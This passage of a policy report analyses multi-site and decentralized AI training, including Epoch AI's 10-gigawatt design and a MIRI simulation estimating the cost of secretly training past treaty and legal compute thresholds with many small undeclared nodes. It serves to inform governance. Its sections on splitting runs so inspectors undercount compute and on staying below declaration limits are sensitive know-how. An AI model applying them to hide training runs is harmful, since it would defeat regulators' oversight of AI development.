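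Smaller customers can now buy such a setup. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 km apart into one cluster. They are linked by dark fiber, which is installed cable that a customer leases and fits with its own equipment.

### Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run

To find out how far ordinary synchronization could go, Epoch AI designed a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. The design puts 23 data centers in the eastern half of the country, next to existing gas plants, each of which has roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of usually idle capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers.

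The sites would house about 3.7 million NVIDIA chips, equivalent to roughly 9 million H100s, or about 60% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. At 30% of their peak speed, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, more than 700 times the estimated training compute of GPT-5.

Epoch AI assumes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active at a time, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion:

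2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

The sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, because different tokens in the batch use different ones. Each site passes partial sums to its two neighbors until every site has the total. With 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second between neighbors, the time for one exchange is:

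72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fiber, which brings the total to about 220 milliseconds. That is less than 5% of the 4.8 seconds, so synchronization would add at most five days to the 100-day run. It would probably add less, because the sites could start sending some gradients before computing the rest.

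The travel time may be optimistic. NVIDIA's signals between Chicago and Ashburn took about twice as long as light would need to travel 1,000 km of fiber each way. If Epoch AI's network had the same delays, an exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, right at the 5% limit.

Batch size matters much more. Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.1-billion-token batch from research on much smaller runs, which found that the largest useful batch grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 63 million tokens. At that size, the sites would need only 0.27 seconds to compute each update, and a 0.22-second exchange would lengthen the run by about 80%. The company would then have to buy far more bandwidth, overlap nearly all of the communication with computing, or exchange less often than every step.

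#### What the network would cost

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Burying 4,800 km of cable, at about $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| About 120 pairs of fibers along the whole route | $32 million |
| About 240 switches at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| Total | about $410 million |

Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and filling them with chips another $150 billion. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction.

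That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gbit/s per channel, each of the 23 links needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, which comes to 345,000 transceivers. The network would stay under 1% of construction costs only if each transceiver cost less than about $1,400, and those that can span the 200 km between neighboring sites probably cost several times as much. But even at $10,000 each, they would add only $3.5 billion, or about 1.4% of the $240 billion project. This still supports Epoch AI's conclusion that a company able to afford the chips could also afford the network.

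At least one company is planning for more bandwidth than the 6 petabits per second the design requires. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes equipment designed for 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. By comparison, the transatlantic cable MAREA carries a thirtieth of the required bandwidth, and Microsoft's network for AI data centers carries up to 400 terabits per second.

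### What long-haul fiber has to deliver

Besides bandwidth, training across data centers depends on network delay and packet loss. Li and colleagues simulated a run on 100,000 chips and raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1,000, about what 200 km of fiber would cause. With data parallelism between the buildings, each training step took 7% longer. When the network also lost 0.02% of packets, the same increase in delay made each step 30% longer. The sender must learn that a packet was lost before resending it, so each loss adds a longer wait over a longer distance. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as the links inside its buildings.

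The type of model also matters. Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters for the amount of computing they do, so they produce a lot of gradient traffic. In one of Meta's tests, with 128 experts and very limited bandwidth, dividing the model's layers between two clusters (pipeline parallelism) was 49% faster than exchanging gradients between them (data parallelism). Epoch AI's design keeps data parallelism for such a model and relies on enormous bandwidth to handle the traffic.

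Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, studies how much of a fiber link's usual quality a training run needs if its sites exchange updates only occasionally, as in DiLoCo. Engineers normally design long-haul links to deliver error-free data 99.999% of the time. In Reddy's simulations, sites could miss 2% of the exchanges with little effect on training, and could send each number in 5 bits instead of 16. Using 5 bits tripled the number of values that one wavelength of light could carry over 1,000 km, while tolerating downtime added only another 6%.

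A single wavelength could carry 168 billion values a second, enough to send an update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about four seconds. A company that exchanges updates rarely would therefore need only a tiny fraction of the fiber in Epoch AI's design.

Some bits have to arrive intact, however, because Reddy's format groups the numbers into blocks of 32 that share a scale, and one wrong bit in the scale distorts the whole block. When one in a million of these scale bits was wrong, training a 70-million-parameter language model failed because the training collapsed. Compression errors could also build up over time. With 4-bit numbers, the increase in error grew from 1.8% after 40 exchanges to 86% after 640, but it disappeared when the central server applied the same rounded updates as the sites. The 5-bit and 2% figures come from a toy model with 22,000 parameters, so they are weak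 evidence of what a large language model would need late in training.

On a slow link, bandwidth matters far more than distance. Suppose a company trained a 32-billion-parameter model on two clusters of 1,000 H100s each, 14,500 km apart and joined by a 25 Gbit/s link. Light would cross that distance in fiber in about 72 milliseconds, but sending a full set of gradients at 16 bits per parameter would take 20 seconds. The clusters could process a batch of 4 million tokens in about one second. If they exchanged full gradients after every batch, they would be idle about 95% of the time, so the company would need a low-communication method.

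### Why companies still prefer one campus

Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large site whenever they can get enough power there. Network links between distant sites can fail, and they make it harder to schedule work and save the state of a run. A company with sites in several states also has to deal with several sets of permits and regulators. A single campus is the safer investment if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as some that don't.

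When companies have the choice, they build clusters like Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in many linked buildings, which Meta used to train its Muse models. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips working "in lockstep".

Keeping that many chips synchronized is difficult even on one campus. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 54,000 chip-hours after recent improvements. At that rate, a job using a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes. Long-distance links would add more causes of failure. Frequent failures also make methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo more attractive, because they let the rest of a run continue when one part fails.

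The main reason to use several sites is access to electricity. Epoch AI notes that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and that utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. It cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers that agreed to cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. It therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to connect several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

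Meta is already preparing to train one model across several data centers. Li and colleagues write that grid limits are forcing the company to expand across regions that may be more than 200 km apart.

### Visible sites, divided totals

Splitting a run across sites this large does not help a developer hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would draw about 300 megawatts and hold the equivalent of roughly 280,000 H100s, nearly three times the size that Scher and colleagues consider hard to conceal. Epoch AI also tracks Prometheus from satellite images, and estimates that it has the equivalent of 536,000 H100s and 471 megawatts of power for its computing equipment.

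An inspector who judged each site alone could still get the run's total compute wrong. The smallest site in the 10-gigawatt design would perform about 3% of the run, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is far above every threshold in the laws and the draft treaty, so they would still apply to the run, but the inspector would badly underestimate its size.

For a run closer to a threshold, the error could determine whether the rule applies. Suppose a company splits 120,000 H100s equally between two sites and runs them at 40% of their peak speed. Together the sites reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days, but each has performed only half of that. Each site's 60,000 H100s would also fall well below the former US order's cluster threshold of about 101,000 H100-equivalents.

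Rules that count connected sites together would avoid this, but they need a clear definition of a site. Meta's Prometheus consists of tents, ordinary data center buildings and space in shared facilities, spread along the full length of a business park. A register that listed each building or landlord separately would split what Meta operates as one machine into many smaller entries.

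## How much training could many small unregistered sites do together?

Inspectors can find data centers like the ones Meta and Google connect, so an evader would have to use much smaller sites. No public record shows anyone secretly training a large model this way. The most detailed estimates come from a simulation that Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in May 2026 to test a draft treaty written by Rahman's colleagues. In the simulation, passing 10²⁴ FLOP with undeclared hardware would cost $1.6 million, passing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cost $31 million, and passing California's 10²⁶ would cost $3.8 billion. The first figure is fairly reliable, but the last rests on large extrapolations, and the resulting model would be much weaker than the figure suggests.

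### What the simulation assumes

Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who keeps every node at or below 16 H100-equivalents, so that none has to be declared. The nodes communicate at 100 Mbit/s with a latency of 100 milliseconds, and the run may last up to 740 days.

The treaty's drafters had expected such connections to be too slow. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that one of their criteria for a networked cluster was a bandwidth of more than 25 Gbit/s between machines. Almost no home has a connection that fast, and developers considered ordinary connections impractical for training. The links in the simulation are 250 times slower than the 25 Gbit/s threshold.

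The simulation covers only pretraining, the stage that needs the most communication and computing. It also assumes that the treaty body is searching for hidden sites, but the search doesn't affect the results because inspectors find no nodes and all nodes finish their work on time.

Rahman's simulator extends the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (2024), which models ordinary clusters under ideal conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu demonstrated their tool by simulating training on gaming cards from 2012. They found that 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion, could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, though nobody came close to doing this at the time. Such simulators show what hardware could do if someone bought enough of it and everything worked, not what is likely to happen.

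### From total FLOP to the quality of the model

Rahman starts with the total FLOP that the nodes perform and reduces it twice:

total FLOP = number of nodes × peak speed × utilization × time

local-equivalent compute = total FLOP × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training. The efficiency η (eta) accounts for spreading the run over many sites, so local-equivalent compute is what a single cluster would need to do the same training work. The factor χ (chi) accounts for models that are too small for the amount of training they get. Quality-adjusted compute is what a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model using the best model size.

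The efficiency is a product of up to four factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first, η_H, accounts for the loss from merging the replicas only every H steps. Rahman sets it to 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so merging every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the compute.

Compression causes another 1% loss, which gives η_comp = 0.99. Rahman assumes that the nodes compress their updates 150-fold, as in the Covenant-72B run. An update for a model with 160 billion parameters is then about 34 gigabits and takes nearly six minutes to send, so a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. The evidence for a loss of only 1% is weak, because Covenant-72B had no matching control run, but even a 10% loss would not change the results much.

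The largest loss in most of the simulated runs comes from averaging many replicas that have diverged. The factor for this loss, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 to 0.15. Its values are based mainly on experiments by Charles and colleagues, in which the loss grew with the number of replicas and shrank with the size of the model. The last factor, η_act, applies only if several nodes share one replica and compress the activations they send each other.

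The published results imply that the merging interval matters a great deal, although Rahman presents it as a minor influence. With 34 nodes and the same model, merging every 19 steps instead of every 20 raises the efficiency by 1.6%, more than ten times what the formula for η_H predicts. Sixteen nodes that merge every two steps reach 82% efficiency, slightly more than two nodes that merge every 18 steps. The simulator's penalty for many replicas must therefore also depend on how long the replicas train between merges. This is plausible because replicas that merge often have little time to drift apart. A faster connection therefore helps mainly by letting the nodes merge more often.

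#### Models that are too small

The factor χ comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. For any amount of compute, the law gives the optimal number of parameters and training tokens. Rahman's results imply an optimum of about 26 tokens per parameter.

A large run can't keep to this balance if every node must hold a complete replica, because adding nodes doesn't increase the size of the model that each one can hold. The additional compute can only be used to train on more tokens. In the 34-node case, a model with 160 billion parameters trains on about 29 trillion tokens, seven times the optimal number. Rahman puts χ at 0.625 for this run, so more than a third of the local-equivalent compute is wasted.

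Some of this waste would be deliberate. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them for longer than the optimum under the scaling law, and Rahman considers χ too pessimistic when the imbalance is modest. But a sevenfold excess is already large, and the biggest simulated runs go far beyond it.

### A run with two nodes

The smallest case shows how the calculation works. Sixteen H100s perform 15.84 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which is exactly the draft treaty's limit. With 8-bit numbers they perform twice as many, 31.68 × 10¹⁵, and the simulated nodes use 8-bit numbers. Rahman's paper does not state the utilization, but 40% reproduces the published totals for every run in which each node holds a full replica. Over 740 days, or 6.39 × 10⁷ seconds, this gives:

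2 × 31.68 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 6.39 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ total FLOP

1.6 × 10²⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of local-equivalent compute

The model has 91 billion parameters and gets only 1.3 times the optimal number of tokens. The last adjustment therefore takes off just 2%.

Two nodes are enough to cross the ban threshold because one can nearly reach it alone. A single undeclared cluster at the treaty's limit would perform 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 740 days and cross the threshold after two and a half years, without any distributed training. The drafters' margin of about two years for one cluster nearly disappears if a second cluster contributes. This result does not depend on optimistic assumptions about low-communication training. With two replicas, Charles and colleagues found no performance penalty compared with data parallelism for models above 2 billion parameters, so an efficiency of 80% looks pessimistic.

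### Why the limit is 740 days

The time limit comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which examines when a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline should start training. Waiting lets the developer buy better chips but leaves less time to train.

Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year. If a run of length L starts slightly later, its speed rises in proportion to g and its remaining time falls in proportion to 1/L. Waiting pays as long as g is larger than 1/L, so the best length is L = 1/g. A developer who trains for longer than that will lose to one who starts later with better hardware. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, which gives the formula Rahman uses:

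longest useful run = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment)

At the growth rates Rahman cites for today, the limit is about 4.5 months. Hardware gives 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, algorithms become three times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. Under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes growth of only 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment. The formula needs continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03:

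1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years, or 740 days

The formula's limit on training time is sensitive to what the developer can change during a run. Sevilla and colleagues added a case in May 2026 in which developers use incoming money to buy new chips midway, so rising budgets give them much less reason to delay starting. With 2022 growth rates, this lengthens the limit from 6.5 to 10.2 months. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its updated estimate for the same reason and gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The training time of leading models has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and should reach that limit around 2027. Leaving out investment makes little difference in Rahman's treaty scenario, where it extends the limit only to about 790 days.

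The assumed software progress of 50% a year matters much more. The draft treaty is meant to stop all progress in algorithms. If it succeeded, the formula would allow a run of more than 11 years, so a treaty that holds back progress also makes very slow cheating worthwhile. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The limit is also economic, so a developer with no rivals to overtake it could keep training for longer.

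### What the nodes could achieve

For each target, Rahman's simulator searches for the cheapest set of nodes whose local-equivalent compute reaches that target. Four of the targets are the training compute of well-known models. The total FLOP figures in the table are the local-equivalent compute divided by the efficiency.

| Target | Nodes | Efficiency η | Total FLOP | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
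|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty's ban) | 2 | 80% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 60% | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 34 | 37% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 26% | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 15% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
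| GPT-5 | 2,880 | 42% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ (California) | 4,706 | 39% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The costs include chips, servers and networking equipment but not electricity, premises or staff, which would add a good deal to the total for thousands of sites.

Existing laws and the draft treaty count all the operations used to train a model, however inefficient the training, so developers would cross the thresholds with less hardware than Rahman reports. About 13 nodes, costing roughly $11 million, would pass the EU's threshold in 740 days, and about 125 nodes, costing a little over $100 million, would pass California's. Rahman's figures are therefore too high for the cost of breaking a rule, but they are too low for the cost of training a model as good as a centrally trained one, especially for larger runs.

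Returns diminish quickly as nodes are added, as the column for quality-adjusted compute shows. A network of 4,706 nodes costs about 124 times as much as one of 34 but provides only 3.3 times the quality-adjusted compute. The cost per 10²⁴ FLOP of quality-adjusted compute is about $1.3 million with two nodes, $4.8 million with 34 and $180 million with 4,706.

In the two largest runs, each replica is split between two nodes, which allows a somewhat larger model of 180 billion parameters. The chips in these runs are idle most of the time because the connections are too slow. Rahman's totals imply that they reach only about 2.7% of their peak speed, compared with 40% in the smaller runs. The 4,706 nodes contain 75,296 H100s, but about 415 H100s at a single site could train an equally good model in the same 740 days at 40% utilization. Those 415 chips would cost about $21 million at Rahman's prices.

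The table may understate what a determined developer could get for $3.8 billion, because the simulator minimises the cost of local-equivalent compute and ignores quality. A balanced model for 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 800 billion parameters, so at least nine of these nodes would have to share each replica. Rahman is least certain about such runs. With eight nodes per replica and cautious assumptions about compression, activation losses alone cut efficiency to 56%, and the quality-adjusted compute of 2,000 nodes is half Rahman's best guess.

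### The effect of bandwidth

Rahman also calculated the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute with slower and faster connections. The national averages are from April 2026.

| Connection | Nodes | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinese average (207 Mbit/s down, 47 up) | 38 | $34 million | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
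| US average (310 Mbit/s down, 57 up) | 34 | $31 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |

At 100 Mbit/s, the hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster would, and at 1 Gbit/s only about 30% more. Bandwidth becomes a real obstacle only far below the speed of today's average home connection. Between 30 and 10 Mbit/s, the cost jumps 24-fold because the simulator switches to splitting replicas between nodes.

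The models in these rows differ in quality, so some comparisons between them are misleading. Compared with 100 Mbit/s, a 300 Mbit/s connection saves about 14% per unit of quality-adjusted compute. Without the adjustment, the saving appears to be 40%, but the resulting model is smaller and more heavily overtrained.

### How far the penalties are stretched

Rahman fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The two-node and seven-node runs stay within the tested number of replicas, but their models are six to ten times larger. The 34-node run has about twice as many replicas as the largest experiment, and the 10²⁶ run has 2,353, or almost 150 times as many.

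Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic and takes Covenant-72B as confirmation. But that run merged only about 17 updates per round and probably had connections much faster than 100 Mbit/s, so it is weak evidence that training works over slow links or with hundreds of replicas. Rahman also assumes that the penalty for using many replicas keeps shrinking as models grow, but Charles and colleagues' largest runs with four replicas did not confirm this.

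Epoch AI made a rougher estimate in December 2025. It took the 1.5-fold increase in compute that eight replicas need and assumed that every further eightfold increase in the number of nodes multiplies the cost by 1.5 again. With 10,000 nodes, training would then take six times as much compute as in a single cluster. The same rule can be applied to Rahman's cases:

| Replicas | Efficiency in Rahman's simulation | Efficiency by Epoch AI's rule |
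|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 87% |
| 7 | 60% | 68% |
| 34 | 37% | 50% |
| 101 | 26% | 41% |
| 625 | 15% | 28% |
| 2,353 (two nodes each) | 39% | 22% |

For runs with up to 625 replicas, Rahman estimates a lower efficiency than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI's simpler method therefore supports the finding that a few dozen small sites could reach 10²⁵ FLOP. For the 10²⁶ run, Rahman's efficiency is nearly twice Epoch AI's. Rahman's figure is high because the replicas in this run merge every three steps, but no experiment has tested whether frequent merging works that well with thousands of replicas. With Epoch AI's efficiency, the run would reach 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute and miss its target. Both estimates start from Charles and colleagues' experiments, so they would share any error in them.

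### Would the model match the frontier?

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" with hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers repeats the claim, calling the models "frontier-level".

The simulation's results do not support this. Its largest run yields 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after quality adjustment, about the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The run meant to match GPT-5 reaches less than a third of GPT-5's estimated compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well balanced GPT-5 is, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

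Frontier training runs have also grown. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ training operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These totals are about 24 and 48 times the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's largest run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* says frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a 48-fold gap equals nearly two and a half years of growth, and the evader's run would take another two years.

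Passing 10²⁶ FLOP no longer puts a developer at the frontier. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 models to have done so by the start of 2027. The largest known data center, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do the quality-adjusted work of all 4,706 nodes in about five hours at 40% utilization.

A secret model could be dangerous without matching the frontier. With the compute used to train GPT-4, an evader using the best methods of 2026 would get a much better model. Under a treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the quality-adjusted compute of the 34-node case would be six times the limit for a new model. The simulation supports the claim that a hidden network could go well beyond the draft treaty's limit, but it does not show that such a network could keep up with companies that train in the open.

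### Data and two years of secrecy

Rahman acknowledges three assumptions that favour the evader: enough training data, two years of undisturbed operation, and nodes that all finish on time.

Rahman writes that the largest runs would need "tens of trillions" of unique tokens, more than anyone has so far assembled from the open web. The configurations in the table imply far more. Training a 180-billion-parameter model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 235 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. The run meant to match Llama 3.1-405B would need about 166 trillion. A developer with less text would have to repeat it many times, and the model would learn less from each repetition. Rahman expects this to reduce quality moderately, but the simulation doesn't include that loss. Data is a much smaller obstacle for the 10²⁵ run, which needs only about 29 trillion tokens, roughly twice DeepSeek-V3's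 total.

Longer runs offer more opportunities for discovery, so Rahman considers a six-month run and writes that the configurations would still exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". That can't be right for the thresholds they were built to reach, because each configuration only just meets its target in 740 days and would do about a quarter of the work in six months. The two-node run would end at 3 × 10²³ FLOP of local-equivalent compute, below the draft treaty's ban, and the 34-node run at 2.5 × 10²⁴, above the ban but well below the EU's threshold. To reach the same targets in six months, an evader would need more than four times as many nodes, because efficiency falls as replicas are added. The 34-node run's quality-adjusted compute would fall proportionally less than its raw compute, from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to about 2.4 × 10²⁴, because the shorter run would overtrain its model much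 less.

Such a run would continue through hardware failures, since methods like Decoupled DiLoCo let the other nodes keep training, but someone would have to fix them. While training Llama 3.1-405B, Meta had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, the two-node run would have about 11 failures in 740 days, the 34-node run about 190, and the 4,706-node run almost 27,000, or 36 a day. Technicians could fix some of these remotely, but for the rest, someone would have to visit one of thousands of undeclared sites.

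## Who could carry out such a run, and how soon?

Rahman's simulated evader needs a very small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, and that about 16 million of them were running. The 34-node network that would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP uses 544 H100-equivalents, or about one in every 37,000 sold. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 H100s running continuously for two years could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the training compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. That is 0.1% of the world's stock, although spreading the chips over many sites would raise the number needed.

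Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of these chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The remaining 29% comes to nearly six million H100-equivalents. The true number is somewhat higher, because the estimate for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips.

### Volunteers and token-funded networks

Volunteer projects could draw on a large pool of consumer hardware. According to Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, 12.5 million graphics cards shipped in three months of 2026. But few owners lend theirs, and Pluralis-8B attracted only 330 contributor nodes. Other projects pay contributors in digital tokens, which brings in people with data-center chips. Covenant-72B used the equivalent of about 440 H100s in an average round. By comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million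 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast how soon such networks could catch up. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralized ones. If both trends continued, Epoch AI wrote, the networks would catch up in five and a half years. The calculation is:

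years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take 5.0 years to close. Five and a half years would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold, and the gap between Grok 4 and Consilience was about 1,700-fold. The growth rate is also uncertain. A 600,000-fold increase is 20-fold a year if it took four and a half years, but only 14-fold a year if it took five. At 14-fold a year, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take more than six and a half years.

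The trend did not continue in 2026. Another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, the largest so far, used 4.8 × 10²³, only 1.7 times as much as Consilience. Over the same period the frontier roughly doubled, from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, so the gap grew slightly, to about 2,100-fold. One year is a short time to judge a trend that depends on a handful of runs. But from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, compute grew just under fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier's long-run trend, so at that rate the networks would never catch up.

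They could still pass fixed thresholds. The table projects when, starting from Covenant-72B.

| Threshold | At 20-fold growth a year | At fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty's ban) | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | March 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Both dates in the first row have passed without such a run, so the later dates look early too.

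The slowdown happened partly because developers changed their aims. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a move "from provability to performance", with several new models trained in parallel after the 40-billion-parameter run. Other projects set records for model size with very short runs. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* mentions a 176-billion-parameter model that its developer had started "for fun" and that had trained for about 140 steps.

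Money is another limit. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in the field had together raised about $145 million, while OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone. That demand also raises costs for small projects that rent their chips. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

A nonprofit that can get chips for free may do better without a volunteer network. In August 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, on about 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing time from the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The planned total is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*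 (2026), which is more than five times Covenant-72B's compute and nearly three times the draft treaty's limit. The run was planned to take about three months on 792 chips in eleven racks.

#### How large could the networks become?

Epoch AI based its upper limits on two existing networks. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which over 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay for Pluralis Research, puts the peak at half that speed and notes that it was temporary, because the project's work on the coronavirus had attracted a surge of interest in March 2020.

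Graphics cards have become much faster since then. Kryś and colleagues report that about 280,000 of them did nearly all of Folding@home's computing at its peak. A reasonable guess is that a good gaming card today does an eighth of the work of an H100. At 30% of their maximum speed, 280,000 such cards would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, before any loss from spreading the run across them. A project of that size would need about 850 times as many contributors as Pluralis-8B had.

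The second network is Bitcoin. Epoch AI values its mining hardware and facilities at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, but the figure shows how much people have invested in hardware when a token rewarded them for it.

Long compares electricity use instead. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use. Long concludes that a network with the right incentives can gather far more computing power than any company. AI companies have since closed much of that gap. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Its computing budget for 2026 is larger than the value of all Bitcoin mining infrastructure.

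From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that their fast growth could last three to six years. At 20-fold growth a year, however, they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, which is how fast the gap to the frontier closes. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that the networks will not catch up this decade. Even at the old pace of 20-fold a year, they would have reached the Bitcoin limit in late 2028, when frontier runs would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 16 times that limit.

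### What the developers hope to gain

Many of the people behind these networks want to weaken the largest AI companies' control over the technology. Brukhman's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) presents decentralized AI as a third competitor alongside the United States and China. In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research promises to use idle hardware and make the network "censorship-resistant".

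Long makes the fullest case for decentralized training in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. If most schools used AI tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies would influence how students understand the world. Smaller countries cannot afford to train frontier models and have little say in their design. In a shared network, a country or an individual could contribute chips in exchange for part ownership and a vote, and everyone would know what data the model was trained on.

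Kryś and colleagues see access to private data, such as conversations, readings from cars and security-camera recordings, as another benefit of decentralized training. The owners of this data are reluctant to give it to an AI company, but might let a model train on it where it is stored. This is the developers' strongest argument, because training in a central data center requires collecting the data first.

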